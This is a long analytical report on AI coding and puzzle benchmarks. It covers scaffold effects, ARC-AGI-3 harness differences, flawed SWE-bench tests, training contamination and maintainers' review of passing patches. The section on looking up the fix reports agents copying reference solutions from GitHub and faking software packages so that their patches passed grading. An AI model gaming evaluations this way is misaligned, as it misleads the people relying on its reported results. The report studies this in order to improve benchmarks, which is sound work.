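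Scaffolds matter more when a task requires a particular procedure. On three benchmarks in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, task-specific scaffolds consistently beat a general one running the same models. Using several agents helps less predictably. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026), a preregistered study, tested three scaffolds on GAIA, a set of questions for AI assistants. On the harder questions, a multi-agent scaffold beat a plain loop with Anthropic's models but not with other companies' models.

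### Whether the gain lasts until the next model

A scaffold's advantage may disappear before its developer publishes, because a new model can do unaided what the scaffold was built to help with. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* reports that SWE-bench Verified scores ranged from 33.6% to 53.6% across scaffolds with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only from 73.2% to 77.6% with Claude Opus 4 and 4.5, even though the second range mixes two models. Some narrowing is inevitable as scores approach 100%, but the relative reduction in unsolved tasks also shrank. The best scaffold left 30% fewer tasks unsolved than the worst with the older model, and 16% fewer with the newer ones.

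*Beyond the Model* (2026) found the same trend when it compared OpenCode, a full coding product, with mini-SWE-agent. OpenCode's lead fell from about 6 points with Qwen3-Max to 2.7 with the later Qwen3.7-Max. With DeepSeek's models, the lead started small, grew in the middle generations and shrank to 0.6 points with the latest, where OpenCode scored 34.3 and mini-SWE-agent scored 33.7.

One explanation is that post-training now teaches models the habits that scaffolds used to impose. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026), a study of agents that do machine-learning engineering, gives this explanation and reports that a stronger model with a basic scaffold tends to close the gap that a specialized scaffold had opened with a weaker model. A scaffold gain that disappears this way was real for the weaker model, but it doesn't add to the gain from a stronger one.

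Better models don't always benefit less from scaffolds. In the GAIA study, scaffolds changed one model's score by up to 28 points, and the prediction that better models would be less sensitive to the scaffold failed. The most capable model gained the most on the harder questions. *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* cites a ten-model comparison of OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent in which the scaffold's benefit shrank with better models on bug repair but grew on open-ended work across a repository. Current models may already handle short repairs without much help, while long jobs still depend on how the scaffold manages memory and tools.

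A scaffold can make up for a smaller model. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), GPT-5.4-mini with an automatically built scaffold outperformed the full GPT-5.4 on all four benchmarks, on test data that the scaffold builder never saw. But this is another unequal comparison, because GPT-5.4 was called directly, without a scaffold.

### GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, bases scores on how few actions a system needs compared with people. In September 2026 the foundation tested GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses and published the results in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The Standard harness, the same for every provider, lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's context management, which keeps the model's hidden reasoning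 between turns and condenses long conversations. The table shows score and cost, to the nearest $1,000, for four of the six reasoning settings.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% for $26,000 | 98.6% for $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% for $41,000 | 99.9% for $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% for $38,000 | 98.0% for $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% for $50,000 | 96.7% for $23,000 |

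The adapter cost less to run at every setting, so a larger budget can't explain the difference. On games that both harnesses solved at the same setting, the adapter used 49% fewer tokens.

OpenAI had argued in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), that the standard setup hides what its models can do. According to OpenAI, the harness discarded the reasoning of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, after every action, so the model had to work out each game afresh. Retaining the reasoning and condensing old context raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, with a sixth of the output tokens. OpenAI trains its models to work this way and uses both settings in ChatGPT and Codex. On this reading, the Standard harness tests the models under conditions they weren't trained for, and the higher score is the better estimate of what a user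 gets.

ARC Prize replied to OpenAI that it leaves provider-specific settings out of its uniform harness to keep comparisons fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. The benchmark's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), also gives evidence that scaffold gains can be specific to the games they were built for. Researchers designed harnesses around three public games, and the foundation then tried them on the others. With a harness, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0.0% on another. In Lehmann and Vahdati's *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026), models built and revised their own harnesses for the games, and the revisions didn't reliably generalize.

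That evidence concerns harnesses written for these games, whereas OpenAI's settings are general features. The settings also worked on the semi-private games, which ARC Prize keeps off the public site, and raised Astra's score at every level of effort. The adapter result therefore seems to reflect real capability. It is less clear how much the same features would help on other tasks. These games require a player to remember what it learned over many turns, so discarding reasoning hurts performance more than usual. On a short task, keeping the reasoning might make almost no difference.

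Even if the higher score describes Astra better, it should not be compared with older results. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* examines a widely repeated comparison of Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which Sol scored in the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% in that harness, so about 55 of the 92 points between the two figures reflect the newer model and 37 the change of harness. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) put the best score in July at 30.2%, less than half of Astra's score in the Standard harness. ARC Prize now reports scores from both harnesses and labels them separately.

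## What SWE-bench tests, and where the tests and tasks are wrong

Even with equal budgets and a shared harness, a comparison is fair only if the grader correctly identifies which tasks each system solved. SWE-bench, the source of many of the gains described so far, grades patches by running software tests. Several groups have checked those tests and found that some reject correct patches, which lowers scores, and others accept faulty ones, which raises them.

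### From a bug report to a graded task

SWE-bench came out in 2023 with 2,294 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Its makers started with issues, the bug reports and feature requests that people file on the code-hosting site GitHub. To resolve an issue, a developer submits a pull request, a proposed set of changes that the project's maintainers merge if they approve. The makers kept merged pull requests that resolved an issue and changed the project's tests.

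An agent receives the text of the issue and the project's code from before the fix, and has to write a patch. It doesn't see the developer's fix, called the reference fix or gold patch, or the tests that came with it. The grader applies the agent's patch and runs two groups of tests. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass after the reference fix, so they check whether the agent solved the problem. Pass-to-pass tests pass both before and after the reference fix, so they catch damage to other features. The agent gets credit only if every test passes.

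Most of the problems arise because developers wrote each task's tests to confirm that one particular change worked, not to judge a different solution from someone who had read only the issue.

OpenAI tried to remove the worst tasks in 2024. Three experts independently reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and the 500 that passed became SWE-bench Verified. Verified mostly measures small fixes to well-known Python projects. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) reports that reviewers estimated an experienced engineer would need less than 15 minutes for 39% of the tasks and between 15 minutes and an hour for another 52%. It also reports that nearly half of the tasks come from the web framework Django and that half of the issues date from 2020 or earlier.

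### Correct patches that fail

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports an audit of the 138 Verified tasks that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers independently reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every problem they raised. The reviewers concluded that 59.4% of these tasks had flaws that made them extremely difficult or impossible to solve, even for the most capable model or person.

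In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests were too narrow, enforcing details of one particular solution. For example, pylint-4551 is about a tool that draws diagrams of Python code but ignores type hints. The reference fix adds a function named `get_annotation`, which the test file imports. The issue doesn't mention this function, so an agent that fixes the diagrams without adding a function of that name fails with an import error before the tests check any diagrams.

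In another 18.8% of the tasks, the tests were too wide, meaning they checked behavior the issue didn't describe. The pull request behind sympy-18199 fixed three separate problems in a function that solves equations in modular arithmetic. The task description covers only the third problem, a missing root, but the tests cover all three. In OpenAI's runs, models often fixed the missing root correctly but failed the tests for the other two problems. Another 5.1% of the audited tasks had other flaws.

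Narrow and wide tests both lower scores. OpenAI's audit was unlikely to find flaws that raise scores, because it examined only tasks that o3 often failed. A test that accepts wrong patches usually lets a model pass, so most tasks with that flaw would be among the 362 that OpenAI didn't review.

### A ceiling near 84%

Of the 138 audited tasks, 82 were flawed, or 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. A solver that passes every sound task and fails every flawed one would score 83.6%. The best published score at the time of the audit was 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier. If the leading model failed all 82 flawed tasks, it had only about 14 sound tasks left to solve, worth 2.7 points. Any further gain would have to come from passing flawed tasks, whose tests reject many correct solutions.

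The ceiling depends on how many tasks are flawed, and estimates of that number have risen. Brand and Denain, writing for Epoch AI, put the share at 5% to 10% in June 2025. In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) had two AI models read the issue and tests for every task and flagged a task as too strict only if both models agreed.

| Estimate | Tasks examined | Judged flawed | Share of all 500 |
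|---|---|---|---|
| Brand and Denain | 40 that none of the top five agents solved | 14 | 5–10%, by extrapolation |
| OpenAI | 138 that o3 did not solve consistently | 82 | at least 16% |
| Aggarwal and Hu | All 500, read by two AI models | 117 | 23% |

Brand and Denain found flaws in 14 of the 40 tasks they inspected, or 35%. If that rate holds for the 85 tasks that no top agent solved, 6% of the benchmark is flawed. Including tasks that only one or two of the five agents solved raises the estimate to 10%. Applying the same rate to OpenAI's 138 tasks also gives about 10%, so OpenAI's estimate is higher because its reviewers found flaws in a larger share of tasks. Sampling error alone is unlikely to explain the difference, since the 95% interval for Brand and Denain's rate runs from about 22% to 50%. They had also tried to judge strictly, to get an upper limit.

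OpenAI's engineers probably found more problems because they put more work into each task. Stronger agents also help, because a reasonable patch that the tests reject points reviewers to a detail they might have missed when reading the tests.

The highest estimate also has weaknesses. Aggarwal and Hu's two models flagged 100 of the 112 tasks that earlier human audits had labeled bad and 4 of the 94 labeled good. But those were clear cases, and the models couldn't see the project's code. One flagged task, django-16667, concerns a date widget that crashes when someone enters an enormous year. The test requires the widget to return exactly "0-0-0", which the issue never mentions. In other flagged tasks, a developer could find the expected wording or order in neighboring code, which would make the test fair.

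Some agents solve flawed tasks even though the tests supposedly reject most correct solutions. On average, 31% of the top 30 submissions to the public leaderboard solved each flagged task, compared with 88% for the other tasks. A score above 84% is therefore possible without any improvement on the sound tasks.

### Passing an unfair test from memory

A model can pass such a test if it saw the answer in training. OpenAI first suspected that this was happening when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that its reviewers had identified as almost impossible. In one of them, django-14725, the tests require a new parameter named `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't explicitly call for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning includes the correct detail that Django added a parameter of that name around version 4.1. If all 31 tasks are among the 82 flawed ones, a model with GPT-5.2's knowledge could score at most 89.8%.

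OpenAI then looked for contamination in models from different companies. It gave GPT-5 the full details of each task, including the reference fix, and had it question a chat version of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview over 15 turns to see what they could recall. One AI judge rated how much new information each reply contained, and another checked that GPT-5 hadn't given the answer away. Every model reproduced the reference fix or exact details of the task description for at least some tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the changed code word for word. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's identifier, reproduced the corrected pattern for checking usernames and the line numbers of the change.

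These transcripts are convincing evidence that the models had trained on some of the material, but they don't show how much this raised scores. OpenAI says that models are more likely to solve a problem they have seen, but its post gives no figure for this effect or for the number of tasks with strong signs of contamination. A model that can recite a fix when prompted might have found it unaided, since most of these fixes are small.

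Memory matters most on flawed tasks. A model can pass a sound task by working out a correct fix, but on django-14725 it has to guess the parameter's name or remember it. Aggarwal and Hu suggest using such tasks to test for contamination. Researchers could ask models released at different times for the unstated details, with and without access to the project's code. If newer models supply more of those details without seeing the code, they are remembering them.

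Knowledge of Django also helps programmers who use Django, so the resulting gain has some value. But it won't help on a company's private software, whose history isn't in any public model's training data.

### Faulty patches that pass

Weak tests raise scores by accepting incomplete patches. *Probe to Generate* (2026) describes one such task, django-11276, whose tests check the output of `escape()` but never run `urlize()`, a related function that also needs a change. A patch that fixes only `escape()` passes every test.

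SWE-bench runs only the test files that the original pull request changed, so a patch can pass even if it breaks something those files don't test. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) ran all of each project's tests on patches from three leading agents. They found that 7.8% of the patches that had passed broke something, which lowered the agents' scores by 3.8 to 5.2 percentage points. Running all the tests would fix this weakness and requires only more computing time.

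The team also had a language model write tests to reveal differences in behavior between an agent's patch and the reference fix, and it found differences for 29.6% of the passing patches. A difference isn't necessarily an error, so they examined 77 of these patches by hand. They judged 22 certainly wrong and 4 correct, and couldn't decide about the other 51. Counting only the certain errors, they estimated that weak tests inflate scores by about 6 points. The true figure could be much higher if many of the undecided patches are wrong.

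In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5 to write tests for code near the fix that the original tests had missed. Their system then generated wrong patches that still passed, and wrote more tests to catch them. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 (19.8%) of the 11,041 passing patches from the top 30 agents. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped to fifth place. Of 100 rejected patches that the team examined, 47 had logic errors and 35 were incomplete fixes.

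Stronger tests can also become too strict. The team inspected the new tests for all 500 tasks and corrected those for 53 tasks because they rejected valid alternative fixes. With the corrected tests, scores fell by 14.6 points on average, or by 11.2 points if the new tests for those 53 tasks are left out. It can be hard to judge whether a test is too strict. In the team's main example, a Django issue called for passing a database password to another program in a new way, and 25 patches failed a new test because they couldn't handle a password that was a number. A careful programmer might have anticipated this, but a reviewer could object that the test imposes an unstated requirement.

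Aggarwal and Hu had Claude Opus 5.5 loosen the tests on the flagged tasks, then regraded 2,186 patches, from the top 30 submissions, that had failed only the tests for the fix itself. Of these, 61% passed. Some of the newly passing patches were probably wrong, because loosening any test lets more patches through. When the team forced the model to loosen tests that neither AI judge had flagged, 29% of the previously failing patches passed. Most of these came from five tasks. In four of them, the patches the team examined had missed a related case that the original test rightly covered.

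If every newly passing patch were correct, each submission would gain between 33 and 60 tasks, with a median of 45, or 9 percentage points. Yu and colleagues' tests would lower scores by 14.6 points on average. The two corrections partly cancel, and each is probably too large, so the average score on Verified may be closer to the truth than either experiment implies. The rankings are less reliable, since all 30 agents changed rank under the stronger tests and 28 of 30 did under the looser ones. If one scaffold leads another by 2 points, it could be fixing more bugs or writing more patches that only pass because the tests are weak.

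### SWE-Bench Pro and its broken tasks

Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and evaluations, built a harder benchmark. Its paper, *SWE-Bench Pro*, reports that the tasks require changes to 107.4 lines across 4.1 files on average. Brand and Denain report averages of 5 lines for the quickest fixes in Verified and 14 for the next group. The public part of Pro has 731 tasks from 11 projects in Python, Go, JavaScript and TypeScript. Each task adds written requirements to the problem description, which should leave models less to guess. At launch, GPT-5 scored 23.3% on Pro, while most leading models scored above 70% on Verified.

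When OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores in February 2026, it recommended Pro, partly because its contamination probe found fewer and milder cases there. It withdrew the recommendation in July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* notes that the best score on Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents with access to the code investigated them, and a researcher made the final judgment that 200 were broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Five software engineers also reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 to be broken, or 34.1%.

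If broken tasks are impossible to pass, a score of 80.3% is hard to reconcile with the estimate that 30% of tasks are broken. The score means the model passed 587 of 731 tasks. If 219 are broken and 512 are sound, the model must have passed at least 75 broken tasks, or 34% of them, even if it solved every sound one. That minimum is 28% with the agents' count of broken tasks and 42% with the engineers'.

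Part of the answer is that some of the flaws counted as "broken" make a task easier. OpenAI names four kinds of flaw. Overly strict tests, prompts that omit a requirement, and misleading prompts lower scores by making correct patches fail. Low-coverage tests raise scores by letting incomplete fixes pass. The engineers chose low coverage as the main problem for 9.4% of the benchmark, or about 69 tasks, and the agents for 4.1%, or about 30. Even if the model passed all of these, it must also have passed at least 20% of the other broken tasks by the engineers' count, or 15% by the agents'.

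A model can sometimes pass a task that reviewers consider unfair by guessing what its strict tests expect. Among the tasks on Verified that Aggarwal and Hu had classified as fine, their AI judges flagged four because the tests checked details such as an exact error message or the order of a list. At least 90% of the top submissions passed each of these tasks, so the agents usually made the same choice as the original developer.

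### Looking up the fix

An agent can also find the answer while it works. The fix for every public task is on GitHub, and some copies of the benchmark's environments included the project's later history, which contained the fix. Jain measured the effect in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, a study for Cursor, which makes coding tools and its own models. An AI auditor judged that Claude Opus 4.8 had retrieved the fix in 63% of its successful runs on Pro. Jain then removed the project history, blocked internet access except to sites that distribute software packages, and ran the benchmark again.

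| Model | Pro, open environment | Pro, sealed environment |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, maximum effort | 87.1% | 73.0% |
| Composer 2.5 (Cursor's model) | 74.7% | 54.0% |

This would explain much of the puzzle for Opus 4.8. With 30% of the tasks broken, a score of 87.1% means the model passed at least 57% of the broken ones. A score of 73.0% would require passing only 10% of them.

Retrieval also inflated the measured progress between models. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a related benchmark in several programming languages, Opus 4.8 scored 14.8 points higher than Opus 4.6 in the open environment but only 6.0 points higher in the sealed one, so about three fifths of the apparent improvement depended on access that the sealed environment removed. That access hardly helped Opus 4.6, which lost less than a point when sealed. Some of the newer model's benefit may have been legitimate, such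 as reading documentation online. Jain notes that the size of the gap between open and sealed scores depends on the prompt, and the gap was smaller for GPT models.

Scale AI found a similar effect while repairing its benchmark. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports that one frontier model copied reference solutions word for word from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, the model still solved 237 of them, or about two thirds. This explains how Jain's auditor could find retrieval in 63% of successes when sealing the environment lowered the score by only 14 points. The other 114 tasks account for 15.6 points on the original benchmark.

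Some agents got credit through changes that weren't part of their patch. The original harness ran the tests in the same container, or isolated software environment, that the agent had used, so other files the agent had changed could affect the grade. Dan and colleagues now copy each patch into a clean container before grading. In several runs, agents that couldn't download a software package had made a fake one, and their patches passed in the agent's container but failed in the clean one.

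### A repaired Pro

For Pro V2, Scale AI and Reflection AI repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and removed 89. Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours reviewing the flagged tasks. When an engineer edited a task's instructions, a second engineer who had not seen the original task or the reference fix had to write a solution from the new instructions and pass the hidden tests. The table groups the tasks by main flaw and gives each flaw's effect on scores.

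| Flaw | Repaired | Removed | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grading software or container decides the result | 228 | 19 | Lowers |
| Tests check something the instructions don't state | 119 | 22 | Lowers |
| Instructions contradict the tests | 10 | 5 | Lowers |
| Tests miss part of the change | 1 | 33 | Raises |
| Instructions give away the solution or tests | 18 | 4 | Raises |
| Other | 15 | 6 | Unclear |

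Flaws that lower scores affected 403 tasks, and flaws that raise them affected 56. The first figure overstates the harm, because 223 of the repairs changed only grading files, often as a precaution against crashes and timeouts. But some individual repairs had large effects. One task asked agents to list the applications installed on a Mac. The hidden test expected "Sample", but the instructions led agents to report "Sample.app", and no system had solved the task. Once the instructions said to remove ".app", all five systems the team tried solved it.

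Claude Opus 5 scored 99.4% and GPT-6 Astra 96.9% on the 642 tasks in V2, with the internet blocked. The weakest of the 11 systems tested, Claude Haiku 5.5, scored 87.2%. So, at least for the best models, most of the remaining failures on the old version were caused by flaws in the benchmark. The differences among the leaders are now too small to rank them. A set of 51 harder tasks still separates the weaker systems, with scores from 52.9% to 98.0%.

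A score of 99.4% probably overstates how many of the patches are correct. The engineers removed tasks when they noticed weak tests but added only one new check to the whole benchmark. When Yu and colleagues strengthened the tests for 150 tasks from the original Pro, agents' scores fell by an average of 16.5 points. Many of the tests they found too weak may still be in V2. Blocking the internet also doesn't prevent a model from remembering the fixes, because the developers published all of them before the tested models came out.

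### What has replaced the benchmark

By late 2026, no single benchmark had taken over Verified's role. Some replacements repair the old tasks. Besides V2, another group released SWE-Bench Pro Verified, which blocks code-hosting sites and revises 102 tasks. Dan and colleagues report that, with the leaks closed, 186 of one model's passes on that version became failures and 15 failures became passes.

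Other benchmarks use new tasks. *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* describes DeepSWE, which has 113 problems in five programming languages, checked by human experts. The problems come from private code to reduce contamination. Artificial Analysis, an independent benchmarking firm, has replaced SWE-bench Pro with DeepSWE in its indexes. The same article covers ProgramBench, which tests whether agents can write new programs from an idea. *SWE-Bench ProMax* tests large-scale refactoring, which means reorganizing code without changing what it does. The best model solved 41.2% of its tasks.

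Snorkel AI's Senior SWE-Bench also grades the quality of the code. *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench* (Ehrenberg, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 has the highest rate of working solutions, 56.8%, but only 15.9% of its attempts also meet the standard for good design. Claude Fable 5 has a lower rate of working solutions, 46.5%, but leads on the stricter measure with 29.1%. Hidden tests alone would have ranked GPT-5.5 first. Grading design brings the benchmark closer to measuring whether a project's maintainers would accept a patch, but it also makes the score depend on a judge's taste.

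Low scores on a new benchmark don't show that its tests are sound. Scores on Pro began at 23.3%, and its flaws became obvious only after models had solved most of its other tasks. Yu and colleagues found that Pro's tests were about as weak as Verified's, even though agents scored far lower on Pro. Audits of Verified and Pro were possible because anyone could read the tasks and, for Verified, regrade the patches that companies had submitted. Outsiders can't do this with private tasks.

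## Would maintainers merge the patches that pass?

A test checks what a patch does when it runs. The maintainers of a project, who may have to read and change the code for years, also care whether it is clear, follows the project's conventions and leaves unrelated code alone. In March 2026, METR published an experiment in which maintainers reviewed patches that the SWE-bench Verified grader had already graded. They rejected most of those that had passed.

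### How METR ran the review

METR recruited four active maintainers of projects in the benchmark, two from scikit-learn (a machine-learning library), one from Sphinx (a documentation generator) and one from pytest (a testing tool). The three projects supply 95 of the 500 tasks. The patches came from runs of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 that Epoch AI did before upgrading its scaffold. The maintainers reviewed 296 of these patches, of which 265 had passed the tests. The other 31 had failed and were included to check whether the grader was rejecting good work. The main analysis counts every patch that failed the tests as one that a maintainer would reject.

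The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, in private copies of the projects restored to their state at the time of each issue. METR didn't tell them whether a person or a model had written a patch. They accepted each patch or requested changes, gave a main reason for any rejection, and estimated how close the patch was to one they would merge. METR had not asked the agents to write tests, so it told the maintainers to ignore missing ones, which favored the agents.

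Reviewers can also reject good work. To measure how often, METR mixed in 47 of the original human fixes, all of which the projects had merged at the time. The maintainers accepted 68% of them. On average, they rated the human fixes 90% of the way to mergeable, so many of their objections probably concerned details.

### Dividing by 68%

METR divides each merge rate by the human acceptance rate, which is 68%. If a model's patches pass the tests on 60 of 100 tasks and maintainers accept 30 of those patches, the raw merge rate is 30% and the normalized rate is 30/68, or 44%. The test score stays at 60% because every original fix passes its own tests. Normalizing shrinks the gap between the two scores from 30 points to 16.

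Across the five models, the test score exceeded the normalized merge rate by 24.2 points on average, with a standard error of 2.7. Without normalization the gap was 34.9 points. These two figures are enough to recover the averages behind them. If a is the average test score and m the average raw merge rate, then

a − m = 34.9

a − m/0.68 = 24.2

which gives a test score of about 58% and a raw merge rate of about 23%, or 33% after normalization. The maintainers accepted roughly 39% of the patches that had passed the tests, compared with 68% of the human ones.

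METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the passing patches, even after allowing for noise in their decisions. By the arithmetic above, the share is 61% before that adjustment and 42% after it. The adjustment assumes that maintainers sometimes reject good patches but never accept bad ones. If they also accept one bad patch in ten, the adjusted share rises to 49%, so "roughly half" is a fair summary.

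The baseline is uncertain because it comes from only 47 reviews, and METR's standard errors don't include this uncertainty. A 95% interval for the human acceptance rate runs from about 54% to 80%. The gap would be about 16 points at the low end and about 29 at the high end, so it is large either way.

### Why maintainers said no

The maintainers chose among three main reasons for refusing a patch. The patch could fail on core functionality, meaning it didn't resolve the issue or had bugs. It could break other code in the project. Or its quality could be too low, for instance because it was verbose or ignored the project's standards.

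Failures of core functionality are the most serious reason for rejection, because the tests had marked those patches as correct. They made up "a meaningful chunk" of the rejections, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, which quotes METR's report. This fits the evidence that SWE-bench's tests are often too weak to catch faulty patches. Requests for cleaner code are less serious, because the agent fixed the bug and had no chance to respond to the reviewer.

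The reasons patches weren't mergeable varied between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed far more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more passing patches that didn't work. Claude Opus 4 barely improved the merge rate, although many patches that would once have failed the tests now failed only on quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly improved quality. GPT-5's patches were of much lower quality than the Anthropic models' patches.

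### Is the gap growing?

METR also fitted a straight line to each score against the models' release dates. Normalized merge rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores (standard error 5.5), a difference that is significant at the 10% level but not at 5%. The table shows both gaps for different choices of data, with standard errors in brackets.

| Data | Average gap, in points | Shortfall in yearly rise, in points |
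|---|---|---|
| All five models | 24.2 (2.7) | 9.6 (5.5) |
| Without GPT-5, leaving only models that led at release | 20.6 (3.0) | 4.1 (12.1) |
| scikit-learn tasks | 18.3 (4.6) | −12.1 (10.0) |
| Sphinx tasks | 23.3 (4.1) | 21.4 (7.6) |
| pytest tasks | 43.1 (5.2) | 23.7 (10.5) |

The average gap is large in every row, but the difference in yearly rise is much less stable. It shrinks by more than half when GPT-5 is left out, and on scikit-learn the merge rate rose faster than the test score, though the standard error there is nearly as large as the effect. METR calls the evidence for a slower rise in the merge rate weak.

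The Entropic Thoughts blog post *Are LLMs not getting better?* draws a much stronger conclusion from the same merge rates, that models had not become better programmers for over a year. It compared three descriptions of the data by leaving out one model at a time and predicting its merge rate from the others. A constant predicted best, with an average squared error of 0.0100, compared with 0.0117 for a single step up in late 2024 and 0.0129 for a rising line.

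With five data points, this test can hardly detect a trend. When it leaves out Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the oldest model by eight months, the line has to be extrapolated back eight months from the other four, and any error is penalized heavily. The constant, which scored best, also implies that nothing improved in late 2024, when the post itself describes a step up. A merge rate counts only complete successes, so it misses the shift from patches that failed the tests to patches that needed only tidying. The post's claim that nobody had measured merge rates as carefully for later models is better supported.

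### What a gap in level means, and what a gap in trend means

A gap in level means the test score overstates how many patches are good enough at a given time, while a gap in trend means this overstatement is growing, so each gain on the test reflects less real improvement than the last. Only a gap in trend would show that improvements on SWE-bench are turning into proxy overfitting.

If maintainers always accept the same fraction of passing patches, the gap in percentage points between the test score and the merge rate widens as the test score rises, even though the passing patches are as good as ever. METR's raw and normalized figures imply that test scores rose by about 28 points a year and normalized merge rates by about 18. If the normalized rate had stayed at 58% of the test score, its average over the period, it would have risen by about 16 points a year, or 12 fewer than the test score.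 The measured difference was 9.6. The slower rise in merge rates is therefore about what a constant ratio would produce, and there is no sign across the five models that passing patches became less mergeable.

If the discount is constant, raising the test score from 50% to 60% increases the share of mergeable patches by about 6 percentage points, adjusted for reviewer noise. The test overstates the gain but still ranks the two versions correctly. This holds only on average. GPT-5's weak quality shows that two models with similar test scores can have quite different merge rates.

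Time horizons, the task lengths at which models succeed half the time, show the difference more plainly. METR put Claude Sonnet 4.5's at about 50 minutes by the tests and 8 minutes by the maintainers' decisions. Both figures are rough, because Verified has few long tasks, and METR had only broad ranges for how long each one takes a person. If both horizons double every d months, and one is k times the other, the shorter horizon reaches the longer one's current value after

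d × log₂(k) months

With k = 6 and a doubling time of 4 months, the delay is about 10 months, however far the models improve. According to The Decoder, Joel Becker, a co-author of the study, argued on X that even two- to tenfold gaps close fast when capabilities double every three to six months. By the formula, those gaps take between 3 and 20 months to close.

The argument fails if the two horizons grow at different rates. If the horizon measured by maintainers' decisions doubled every 5 months while the horizon measured by tests doubled every 4, the delay would begin at about 13 months and lengthen by 3 months every year. METR's data are too imprecise to show whether the rates differ, since the 95% interval for the difference in doubling times runs from −158 months to 2 months.

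### One wrongly rejected issue in 27

The study relies on the grader being right when it fails a patch. To check this, METR had maintainers review 31 failed patches covering 27 issues and found only one issue where the grader had rejected a valid patch. That seems hard to reconcile with the audits that judged many of Verified's tests too strict.

However, the audits asked whether a task's tests would reject some correct solution, while METR asked whether maintainers would merge a particular patch that had failed. A patch that fails an unfair test can also be wrong, or it can be correct but fall short on quality, as most passing patches did. Suppose the grader wrongly failed 20% of the 27 failed patches, and maintainers merged 39% of those, the same rate as for passing patches. They would then merge about 2 of the 27, so finding 1 is not surprising.

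The sample of 27 failed patches is also small, and METR notes that it didn't choose the patches at random. Maintainers would have merged 1 of the 27 (3.7%), with a 95% interval of about 0.1% to 19%. Correcting for the observed 3.7% barely changed METR's results. Even if maintainers would have merged 19% of all failed patches, the average gap would still be about 12 points. Over-strict tests could therefore account for up to half of the measured gap, but probably not all of it.

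### One attempt, no feedback

METR does not claim that the agents were incapable of writing mergeable code. Each had one attempt, in one scaffold, and never saw a reviewer's comments, whereas a human developer usually revises a patch after review. Better prompting might prevent many of the complaints about style. The review setting was also artificial. The projects' automated checks could not run on the old code, so maintainers had no test results or style warnings from them. A maintainer might also have recognized a fix that the project had already merged.

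An earlier study gives some idea of how much work a rejected patch needs. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects, and 38% of its attempts passed the human authors' tests. METR staff then reviewed 15 patches, only four of which had passed the tests, and judged none ready to merge. All four passing patches lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation. The reviewers estimated that fixing these four would take 26 minutes each on average, about a third of the 1.3 hours the tasks had taken the original developers.

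That study can't be compared directly with the later one because its human fixes averaged more than 500 changed lines, versus 17 in the Verified sample, and METR's staff applied the projects' rules on tests and documentation in full. But the repair times show that a rejected patch can still save most of the work, even though it adds nothing to the merge rate.

### Later models and cheaper reviewers

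The newest model in METR's review dates from September 2025. The closest later measurement is FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, had more than 20 maintainers write 150 tasks for their own projects, along with the conditions a patch must meet to be merged. Some conditions are blockers, such as correct behavior or staying within the scope of the task, and a patch that fails any blocker scores zero. Other patches are scored on the weighted criteria they meet.

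Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with 51.8% on all 150 tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 13.4% on the hardest 50. These figures imply roughly 87% on the easiest 50, so the overall score depends heavily on which tasks the company includes. The announcement has no tests-only score for the same patches, so it can't show whether the gap METR measured has narrowed. It also reports each model's score at its best reasoning setting, which slightly favors models with more settings.

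One of Lu's examples shows how close these judgments can be. A task required every warning in a C++ program to be printed with a new function. Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines the old way. The output was identical, but the patch failed the maintainer's blocker because a later change to the function would have split the message. Many maintainers would agree with that decision, but a critic could call the blocker an unstated requirement. Auditors make the same complaint about SWE-bench's narrow tests.

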